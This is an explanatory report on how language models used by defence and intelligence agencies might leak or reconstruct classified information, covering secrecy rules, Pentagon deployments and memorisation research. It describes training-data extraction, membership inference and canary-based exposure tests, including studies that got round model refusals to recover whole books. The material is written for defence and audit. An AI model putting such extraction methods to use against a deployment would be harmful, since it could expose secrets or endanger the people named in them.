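# Preventing Language Models from Leaking or Reconstructing Classified Information

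## Classified information and the four ways a model can disclose it

A large language model is a program that learns patterns of language from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what is likely to come next. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use such models to summarise reports, search archives and draft documents. Some of this work involves classified information, which a government has formally ruled would damage national security if disclosed. A model may pass that information to people who are not authorised to see it. It may also infer a secret by combining unclassified facts, even if it has never handled classified information.

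Preventing language models from disclosing classified information is partly a machine learning problem and partly a secrecy law problem. Secrecy rules are hard to apply to a trained model because they cover documents and named people, and a model does not store its training material as documents and cannot reliably identify its users. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, especially the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

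### How the secrecy system works

In the United States, the power to classify information comes from the president. Under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, an official may classify information only if the official has the authority to do so and the government owns or controls the information. The information must also fall within one of eight subject areas, such as military plans, intelligence sources or foreign relations, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

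The classification level of information depends on the harm to national security that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, and is classified without an official having to decide that it should be.

Few officials make these original decisions, but far more people apply them. An analyst who draws on a Secret report in a new memo, for example, must carry the marking over, normally paragraph by paragraph. Language models make this harder, because if a model blends five marked paragraphs into one sentence, someone has to work out how to mark the result. The Pentagon hopes that AI will also do some of this work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*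 (2026) reports that a pilot begun in October will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive military information. The memo behind the pilot attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

A clearance is a finding that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also need it for their work, a requirement called need-to-know. Some information is held in compartments, subdivisions open only to people admitted by name, whatever their clearance. If files on informants abroad reach an engineer who works on submarines, that counts as an unauthorised disclosure even if the engineer has a Top Secret clearance, because the work doesn't require those files. These restrictions are meant to limit what any one careless or disloyal person can give away.

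Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which ranks below the classified levels, is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as personnel records, certain technical drawings or procurement details. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A large collection of CUI can therefore contain classified information even if every page is correctly marked as CUI.

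When classified information reaches a system or person not authorised to hold it, security staff call the event a spill. They isolate the affected machines, trace who received the material and delete the copies. An employee who pastes a Secret paragraph into a public chatbot has caused a spill, even if the chatbot never repeats it. Copies may sit in the conversation history and in the chatbot company's logs, where staff can look for them. If the company has trained a model on the conversation, deleting those copies does not remove whatever the model learned from it.

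Under the executive order, publishing classified information without authorisation does not automatically declassify it. When WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House budget office reminded federal employees that the cables were still classified and that they should not open them on unclassified government computers. One reason for this rule is that a leak leaves foreign governments unsure whether a document is genuine, complete or current, and an official who treats the document as public removes some of that doubt.

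Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where some leaked documents remain legally classified. A commercial model may therefore be able to repeat classified text even though no official ever gave it any. An agency that installs the model takes on that risk.

### Where a model holds information

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it predicts the next token from the text it receives. A token is a word or a piece of one. During training, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model writes fluently and can state many facts.

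What a model learns from one report is spread across many weights that it also uses for everything else it does, so nobody can remove the report from the model by finding and deleting a file.

The text that a model receives for the task in hand is its context. This usually contains more than the user's question. An agency may add standing instructions that the user never sees, and the context also holds the earlier part of the conversation and any attached documents. The model predicts a token, the software appends it to the context, and the model predicts again. In symbols, each step computes

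P(next token | context; weights)

and the software picks a token from the resulting probabilities. The expression is worth keeping in mind, because it means that a secret can reach the output only from the weights, from the context, or from some combination of the two.

Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing from a session after it ends. The software around the model, however, may well keep the conversation, the uploaded files and a log. A company's promise that it "does not train on" its customers' data therefore covers only the weights, not who can read the stored conversations.

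Fine-tuning and retrieval are the two common ways to give a trained model specialised knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller body of text. A navy might fine-tune a model on its maintenance manuals so that the model handles their vocabulary properly, and the weights would then encode some of the manuals' content as well as their style. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a separate store of documents and places them in the context, and the model uses them to answer the question without any change to its weights.

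Retrieval gives an agency more control over who sees a document than fine-tuning does. With retrieval, the agency can withdraw a document from the store and check a user's permissions before each search. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this control over individual documents, because the documents are trained into one set of weights that every user queries.

### The four ways of disclosure

The examples in this table are invented.

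| Way of disclosure | Where the secret comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From the weights | Text on which someone trained or fine-tuned the model | An agency fine-tunes a model on ten years of intelligence cables. An analyst asks for help with a routine cable about a port, and the model fills in the name of an informant there. |
| From the context | Text that the model is working with at the moment | An embassy gives its assistant a Secret negotiating brief and asks for a press statement. The draft hints at the lowest price the government would accept. |
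| Through retrieval that ignores permissions | A document store that the user may not read in full | A supply clerk asks why a shipment is late. The search program runs with an administrator's access, finds a compartmented exercise plan and hands it to the model, which explains the delay from it. |
| By reconstruction | Material that does not state the secret | A user asks a model to compare public tenders, job advertisements and planning notices. It works out which base will receive a unit that the government has not announced. |

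In both the clerk's case and the embassy's, the model disclosed material from its context, but the fault lies in different places. The embassy's assistant needed the negotiating brief for its task, and the model disclosed part of it. The clerk's assistant should never have received the exercise plan through retrieval. An ordinary permission check before the search would have prevented that disclosure however the model behaved, so an agency that blames the model will spend its effort on the wrong component.

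In the informant example, the analyst may hold a Top Secret clearance and work for the same agency, but it is still a disclosure because the analyst has no need-to-know. Leaks between departments through a shared model are in some ways harder to deal with than leaks to the public, because an agency can keep outsiders off its network, while its own staff need access for the model to be of any use.

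Unlike the other three, reconstruction involves no mishandling of a classified document, and the system may not contain one. Secrecy law already has a rule on compilation for this problem, but the rule helps only where an official has noticed that a set of items reveals something sensitive when combined. Skilled analysts have always been able to draw such inferences from open sources. A model may allow people who would never have spent weeks on the reading to draw them with much less effort.

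None of the four kinds of disclosure requires an attacker. All the users in the table asked reasonable questions. A hostile user can look for the same weaknesses deliberately and will try repeatedly.

### What agencies run now

Agencies' first classified deployments kept classified information out of the model's weights. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on a cloud for US intelligence agencies that had no connection to the internet. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive responsible, said the company had kept the model static. It could read files but could not learn from them, so it could not later reveal to one user what another had asked. This prevents the first kind of disclosure in the table for the agencies' own secrets, but not the other three, because a static model still works from its context, receives whatever a search program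 fetches, and can reason.

By early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic alone for this kind of work. According to a February Reuters story carried by teiss, Anthropic was the only AI company available in classified settings, and only through third parties. Its Claude model was part of Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir. The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over the uses that Anthropic's terms allowed. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal district judge ruled against the designation. A second case, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in September.

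Meanwhile, the Pentagon looked for replacements. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Some of the companies were still settling their contracts on the day of the announcement, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

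Four months later, in September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported his view that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. By then, people working in Maven had used newer versions of ChatGPT and of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI business. Resilience is a strong reason to use several suppliers, but doing so gives security officers more software, logs and company staff to keep track of. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

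Most military users access these models elsewhere, on an unclassified platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of some 3 million service members, civilians and contractors, and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are authorised for Impact Level 5. Vincent (2026) noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that this is the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Users may enter CUI into the platform, but not classified information.

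Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the total at one million people after two months, and the department's May announcement put it at 1.3 million after five. In September, Graham (2026) reported a newer figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. About half a million users were "power users", according to Harper's (2026) *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Much of what they do is routine paperwork in planning, logistics and administration.

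Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. This prevents disclosure through the models' weights, but the product also stores files and projects, which contain whatever staff put into them. With 2 million people using it in a week, some will probably enter classified material by mistake. The platform also collects controlled unclassified information (CUI) from across the department, which can add up to a classified compilation without anyone intending it.

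The risk also depends on how extensively GenAI.mil connects to other systems. One official told Vincent in September that users could not build agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own) on the platform or use it inside an email inbox. The Pentagon had announced in May that there were hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the official's experience may not have been typical. A missing connection protects secrets because it keeps the assistant from reading, and therefore leaking, what is in the other system.

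But the same official pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official did not describe taking government documents home, but a gap that wide gives less careful colleagues a reason to, and each classified document they took home would be a spill.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The static design had ruled out such training. The report was the first known sign that makers of large language models, such as OpenAI or xAI, might train directly on classified material. The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, says that earlier contracts had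 covered older computer vision models and commercially available data. Models were already in use on classified networks, including to analyse targets in Iran, but they were not trained on the data they processed there.

Training would take place in data centres that the government had accredited for classified work. A company would supply a copy of its model to be trained on the classified data, so the version it sells to everyone else would stay separate from that data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before training on classified data, the Pentagon would try the method on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite imagery, to find out how well the resulting models perform.

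Training a model on classified documents might give it long familiarity with how an intelligence service writes, what its abbreviations mean and which details usually matter. Retrieval can put a few relevant reports in front of the model, but it cannot provide that familiarity. However, training would also put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the weights, where no permission check applies to them individually.

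The plan's safeguards protect mainly against outsiders. Using a separate copy of the model in an accredited building keeps secrets out of the commercial product, and clearances address the risk from the company's staff. But once the copy is in service, its users will be Pentagon personnel with different clearances and different needs to know, and none of these safeguards determines what each user may learn. The trial on unclassified data tests whether the model is useful. It could also test for leaks if the Pentagon planted marked records in the training data and checked whether the model reproduced them, as researchers already do with ordinary models.

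Public reporting through November 2026 does not indicate that training on classified data has begun. The May agreements concern deployment. Vincent's September article refers to "military-tuned" models, but this does not establish that they were tuned on classified text, because a company can adapt a model to military use with unclassified manuals or by changing its standing instructions.

Public information on such projects may become harder to find. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, a regular source of it, has become the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging the new office to share as much as the old one had.

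At least one other country appears to have gone further. The Guardian reported in March 2025, after an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages in Arabic. The unit wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could answer questions about people under surveillance. Training was still going on in the second half of 2024, and the Guardian could not establish whether the unit had since started using the model.

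Intercepts are especially sensitive training data. The people recorded in them have an interest in their privacy, and the unit needs to keep secret whose calls it can hear. A model that repeated even a dull conversation word for word could reveal that secret.

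## Memorisation: when training text can be recovered from a model

If an agency trains a model on classified reports, people who use the model may be able to recover some of that text. Models store some of their training documents, occasionally in full. For years many researchers thought the risk of recovery was small, because a large model predicts new text almost as well as the text it trained on, which suggests that it has learned general patterns rather than individual documents. That is true on average, but even a few exceptions matter when the documents are secret.

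The public evidence comes from books, web pages, personal data and test secrets that researchers planted. It shows what encourages memorisation, but it cannot give the leak rate of a model trained on an intelligence archive.

### What counts as memorised

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store the text in a form that someone can recover. Extraction means recovering that text by querying the model or examining its weights. A successful extraction proves that the model had memorised the text, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because a better method might have succeeded.

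Most experiments look for verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a passage word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string "extractable with k tokens of context" if the string directly follows some k-token passage in the training data, and the model produces the string when it is given that passage and always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

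An outsider may not have the words that precede a passage in the training data. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, separate "discoverable" text, which the model produces when given those words, from "extractable" text, which someone can obtain with a prompt written without access to the training data. An agency can use the first measure to find out what its model holds, but the second is closer to what a stranger could get. An agency's own staff fall in between, since an analyst may legitimately have the opening of a report but not the rest.

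Both tests give a yes or a no. In normal use, however, the software picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the true continuation would appear. For a continuation of 50 tokens, t1 to t50, the probability is

p = P(t1 | prefix) × P(t2 | prefix, t1) × … × P(t50 | prefix, t1 … t49)

This product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. p is almost never that high for text the model has not memorised. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts.

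Counterfactual memorisation measures how much training on a particular document improves a model's ability to predict it. Researchers train one model with the document and another without it, then compare how well the two predict it. If they do equally well, the first model's prediction did not depend on having seen the document. This is the best way to separate memory from good guessing, but retraining a large model for every document is too expensive, so researchers train a few models and leave a batch of documents out of each.

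A model can also output a fact without storing any sentence that states it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which completed a San Francisco street address with a correct postcode. Much of the research on verbatim copying serves copyright disputes, where the wording matters, but secrecy law protects the information, so a paraphrase of a Secret paragraph is still Secret. A model could therefore pass every test for verbatim copying and still describe a submarine's patrol area in different words.

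Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a document the attacker already has, so it recovers no text. The simplest method checks whether the model gives the document an unusually high probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues call membership inference the least revealing attack on training data, but a foreign government could use a reliable membership test on the agency's own model to confirm that a leaked document is genuine.

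Membership tests work poorly on models trained on very large datasets. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights and scored membership tests on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. Some tests scored 0.97 on models from which the researchers could extract no training text. But scores fell as the training data grew, and the researchers predict a score of about 0.5 for the average document in a typical modern model's training data. A model fine-tuned on a small archive is closer to the models trained on less data, where the tests worked better.

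### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

An agency can test how readily its training method makes a model memorise secrets by planting false ones in the training data and checking the trained model for them. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls these planted secrets canaries. One canary was the sentence "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. General skill with language does not help a model predict random digits, so if the model assigns the planted number a higher probability than the alternatives, it must have learned the number in training.

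After training, the researchers calculate the probability that the model gives to the planted number and to every other number of the same form, and rank them. They then compute

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true one)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log2(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log2(1) is 0, so the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. An attacker using the model would then find the number on the first guess, instead of needing half a billion guesses on average. If the number ranks thousandth, the exposure is about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

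The model in the experiment was tiny, with about 600,000 weights, and was trained on five megabytes of financial news plus the canary. Out of a billion possible numbers, it gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. The next few candidates were also near misses.

Yet someone who typed the opening words would not have obtained the number, because the most probable first digit was 0 and the planted number began with 2. Testing only whether the model completes the sentence correctly would have missed a secret that a ranking found at once. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same measure to fine-tuned models because comparing the true code's probability with those of the alternatives can reveal slight memorisation when the generated answers show none.

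A larger training set weakens memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues also planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. The model did not measurably memorise canaries that appeared about once in a billion sequences. After 10,000 insertions the exposure reached only 10 bits, which made the canary about a thousand times as likely as a random alternative but still far from recoverable. But when the researchers trained small, separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, they recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested.

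Exposure depends on the length of the candidate list, so low exposure does not always mean low risk. Suppose a foreign service knows that one of 1,000 officials is passing secrets to an agency, and the agency's model ranks the right name fifth. The exposure is log2(1,000) − log2(5), or about 7.6 bits. This is well below 30, but it leaves only five people to investigate. To get this ranking, the service would need the probabilities the model gives each name, or enough repeated answers to estimate them, and an agency can make both harder to get.

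### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

The first large demonstration of memorisation in a model trained on web text came in 2020. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples, mostly ones to which the model assigned a much higher probability than a second measure predicted. More than 600 were verbatim copies of training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. They included one person's name, address, email, phone and fax numbers. Some of the copied strings each appeared on only one web page, although a page can repeat a string many times.

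Two years later, Carlini and colleagues measured what makes a model more likely to reproduce its training text. They used four GPT-Neo models, with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, whose 825-gigabyte training set is public. They gave each model passages from that set and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They deliberately included many heavily repeated passages in the sample, so the rates of exact reproduction are useful for comparison but do not describe the whole training set.

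Models reproduced more training text when they were larger, when the text was repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models were far more likely to reproduce passages repeated often in the training data, and rarely reproduced those repeated only a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given the 50 tokens that came before them in the original text, and 65% when given 450 tokens.

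To check whether larger models complete more passages only because they are better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Memorisation must therefore account for most of the difference.

Some memorised text can be recovered only by prompting the model with a long stretch of the text that precedes it, which makes auditing harder. It also means that someone who already has part of a document is best placed to extract the rest.

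### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained about them had to be memorised. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704. They calculated how many bits they would need to encode each string using the trained model, and counted the reduction from 704 as the amount the model had memorised.

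Total memorisation rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). By that figure, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Such a model may train on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it cannot memorise most of it.

By contrast, an agency's archive of 100,000 reports, each 500 words long, would come to roughly 300 megabytes of plain text, which would fit into that capacity ten times over. Morris and colleagues found that models with spare capacity completely memorised small sets of random strings. The size comparison is rough, because a model has already used much of its capacity for other things before an agency fine-tunes it.

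The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used a similar method with a different family of models and random labels, reported about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that put the capacity for facts at about 2 bits per parameter. Even at the lowest of these figures, the 8-billion-weight model in my example would have room for the archive, so limited capacity would not protect the archive from being memorised.

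When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more English text than it could hold, it most strongly memorised the passages with the rarest words. Nearly all of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Intelligence reports are full of transliterated names, code words and other strings that appear almost nowhere else, so they may be unusually easy to memorise.

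### Recovering whole books

Cooper and colleagues studied individual works instead of averages. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and measured the probability that the model, given a 50-token passage, would produce the next 50 tokens of the book.

Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. On average, it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection the books came from. About 91% of the Harry Potter book was in passages that the model would complete correctly at least once in a hundred attempts, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. The researchers then used the model to regenerate almost the entire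 Harry Potter book from its first few words.

They also tested Llama models on books published after training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold, which is good evidence that the method detects memorisation rather than chance.

A low average leak rate therefore does not show that an agency's most sensitive document is safe. Having part of a document can also make extraction easier. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the Llama model when they supplied 50 tokens of true text before each passage, and nearly 80% when they supplied 800. Someone with a redacted report has long stretches of true text around each gap, and a model trained on the full version might fill in some of the gaps.

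Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack, such as output filters and training to refuse requests for copyrighted text. These safeguards have failed before. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes extracting more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short piece from the start of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

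| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank their safety. Most attempts, each pairing one model with one book, recovered 10% or less of the book. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of three other books, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The attempts recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have trained on.

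GPT-4.1's low figure partly reflects its refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers point out that it may still have memorised the rest, and requests that began at later chapters could bring out more. A model that refuses to repeat a secret is less reassuring to an agency than one that never stored it, because a refusal can fail on a later attempt and offers no protection if someone steals the weights.

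Famous books are also an extreme case, because people quote them very often online, whereas most classified reports exist in few copies. The experiments show that a model can memorise long texts, but not that it would memorise an ordinary report.

### How much of the leakage is guessing

Personal data is in some ways a closer match to an agent's name or a covert phone number, but the evidence that models memorise it is more disputed. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many apparent leaks are guesses from clues in the prompt. For example, a model given a person's full name may correctly answer with an address of the form firstname.lastname@gmail.com even if that address was never in its training data.

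Researchers tested three models with up to 13 billion weights on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. For each prompt they computed a cue score, essentially the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with the answer, as a fraction of the answer's length. The largest model produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the true preceding text. The average cue score was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong cues, almost no successes remained. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

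Other tests supported the same conclusion. Strong cues raised the probability of the right answer about as much for people outside the training data as for people in it. When the researchers simply asked for lists of addresses and numbers, fewer than 1% of the results matched real ones in the data. Eight membership inference methods did little better than chance.

This is a serious correction to studies that treat every correct answer as a memory. It does not undermine the work on books, where the preceding passage rarely contains the next one and unseen books produced almost no false alarms. Some of the high-cue answers may still have been memories, but they are poor evidence of memory. Luo and colleagues left out fine-tuning and attacks that examine the weights, both of which matter for a model trained on an agency's own archive.

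A model's correct guess can damage secrecy as much as memorised text. If a model infers a covert office's phone number from a neighbouring extension, the user learns the number just as if the model had memorised it. The remedy differs, however, because removing the document that states the number would not stop the model from guessing it.

The amount of research on memorisation does not show how important it is. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy and machine learning and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. The other 8% dealt with inference, aggregation and leaks from a model's context.

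### Fine-tuning on a small, repetitive archive

Fine-tuning on an agency's archive of reports would combine several conditions that favour memorisation. The archive is small compared with the model's capacity, and developers often train on such data several times. The archive also comes last in training, and Xiong and colleagues report that models tend to forget early examples and retain later ones.

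A model can memorise text that is repeated only a few times in its training data. In one experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues inserted a false social security number into a translation model's training data, which contained 100,000 sentence pairs. After one insertion, the number was 1,000 times as likely as chance, and after four, the model had memorised it completely.

Official reports also follow templates. A model soon learns the standard headings and stock phrases, which leaves mainly the names, places and dates to distinguish one report from another. Such reports resemble a canary, which is a fixed sentence with one unpredictable slot. The template also gives every user some of the text that actually precedes these details. A common heading alone will not single out one report among thousands, but a heading with the right date and place might.

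How much a model memorises depends partly on how it is fine-tuned. Many developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which training an adapter led to less memorisation than fine-tuning only the model's final layer. Even so, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for an adapter on one small model, and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits. Picking one name from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, so in principle the adapter could store a million such names.

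Later training to make a model helpful or cautious may not remove what it memorised during fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues describe work on computer code in which most of the memorised material survived this later training. They also describe an attack in which fine-tuning made a model more likely to output personal data from its original training. An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model might therefore add its own secrets to the model and also make leaked documents from the web easier to recover.

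### An agent's name and a code name

Suppose an agent's name appears in one report. If that report were a single page in a web-sized training set, the results from Smart Compose and GPT-Neo suggest the model would probably not reproduce the name. The risk would be much higher if the agency fine-tuned a model on several passes through a small archive. Even a rare name may appear a dozen times in that one report. A foreign service with a shortlist would need the model only to rank the name near the top of the list, not to write it.

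No published result gives a probability for this case. The agency could estimate one by adding reports about fictional agents to the training data, with names that appear as often as the real ones, and measuring the names' exposure after training. It should run this test on a trial model to get the estimate before anyone uses the real model.

A model will almost certainly learn a code name that appears in thousands of its training reports, and the analysts on the programme will want it to, but the usual measures of memorisation can miss it. Each report uses the name in a different sentence, so a search for copied 50-token passages may find nothing. A counterfactual test that removes one report will also find nothing, because thousands of others still contain the name. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a model learns, does not protect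 the name either unless the agency treats all the reports on the programme as one record.

In their work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues chose to study rarer strings, but they recognised that common ones can also be sensitive. The name of an unreleased product, for example, might appear throughout a company's files. For a compartmented programme, the useful comparison is between a model trained on all the programme's reports and one trained on none of them. If only the first model connects the programme's code name with a particular base or unit, anyone who can query that model may learn of the connection, even if they don't belong to the compartment.

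### Telling a real secret from an invented one

A model that has not memorised a secret may still produce something that looks like one. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, it wrote scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but no passage was long enough and close enough to the original to count as a copy. A reader without the book could not have known that the text wasn't copied. Similarly, a model could invent an intelligence report with the right format, a real embassy and a plausible name, but with every important detail false.

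Even when the true text appears, nothing identifies it as true. Cooper and colleagues note that a passage at their threshold might take a thousand attempts to extract, with no indication of which answer is real. The near misses in *The Secret Sharer* pose a similar problem, since a phone number with one wrong digit looks as convincing as the right one.

This uncertainty gives an agency some protection, but I would not rely on it.

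Attackers can sort a model's answers to find those most likely to be memorised. In the GPT-2 experiments, 67% of the candidates chosen by the best selection method were verbatim training text. A foreign intelligence service can also compare the answers with its own travel records and intercepts. If it identifies the wrong person, someone who never worked for the agency may be harmed.

The same question is harder for the agency. Whoever compares a suspicious answer with the original files needs access to every compartment it might have come from. A search for matching words will miss a paraphrase. Officials also can't safely correct the record in public, because if they deny the false answers, their silence about the others will suggest which ones are true.

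## Limiting what a model retains: filtering, differential privacy and unlearning

Secrets are easiest to remove before training, when developers can filter sensitive and repeated text out of the data. During training, developers can use differential privacy to limit how much any one record changes the weights. After training, they can try to remove memorized information from the model, which is called unlearning. These measures apply only to the weights, so they don't protect documents that reach the model through its context.

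### Removing duplicates

Repetition encourages memorisation, so removing duplicates is an easy first step. Developers often compare whole documents or paragraphs, which misses repetition inside a single document. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised web addresses from the WikiLeaks release of emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Only one training document contained the addresses, but email replies usually quote earlier messages, so an address that someone sent once could appear tens of times. From another document, which contained a list of web addresses, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times.

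Intelligence reporting probably has the same weakness, since cables quote the cables they answer and weekly summaries repeat daily ones. An agency should therefore remove repeated passages rather than repeated files. This won't remove a code name that appears in thousands of different sentences.

### Filtering out a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model ignorant of a whole subject, in this case biology related to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and measured their knowledge of the subject with a public set of harmless stand-in questions.

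The filter had two stages. First, another language model compiled a keyword list from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled examples, could then select which of the rest to remove. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

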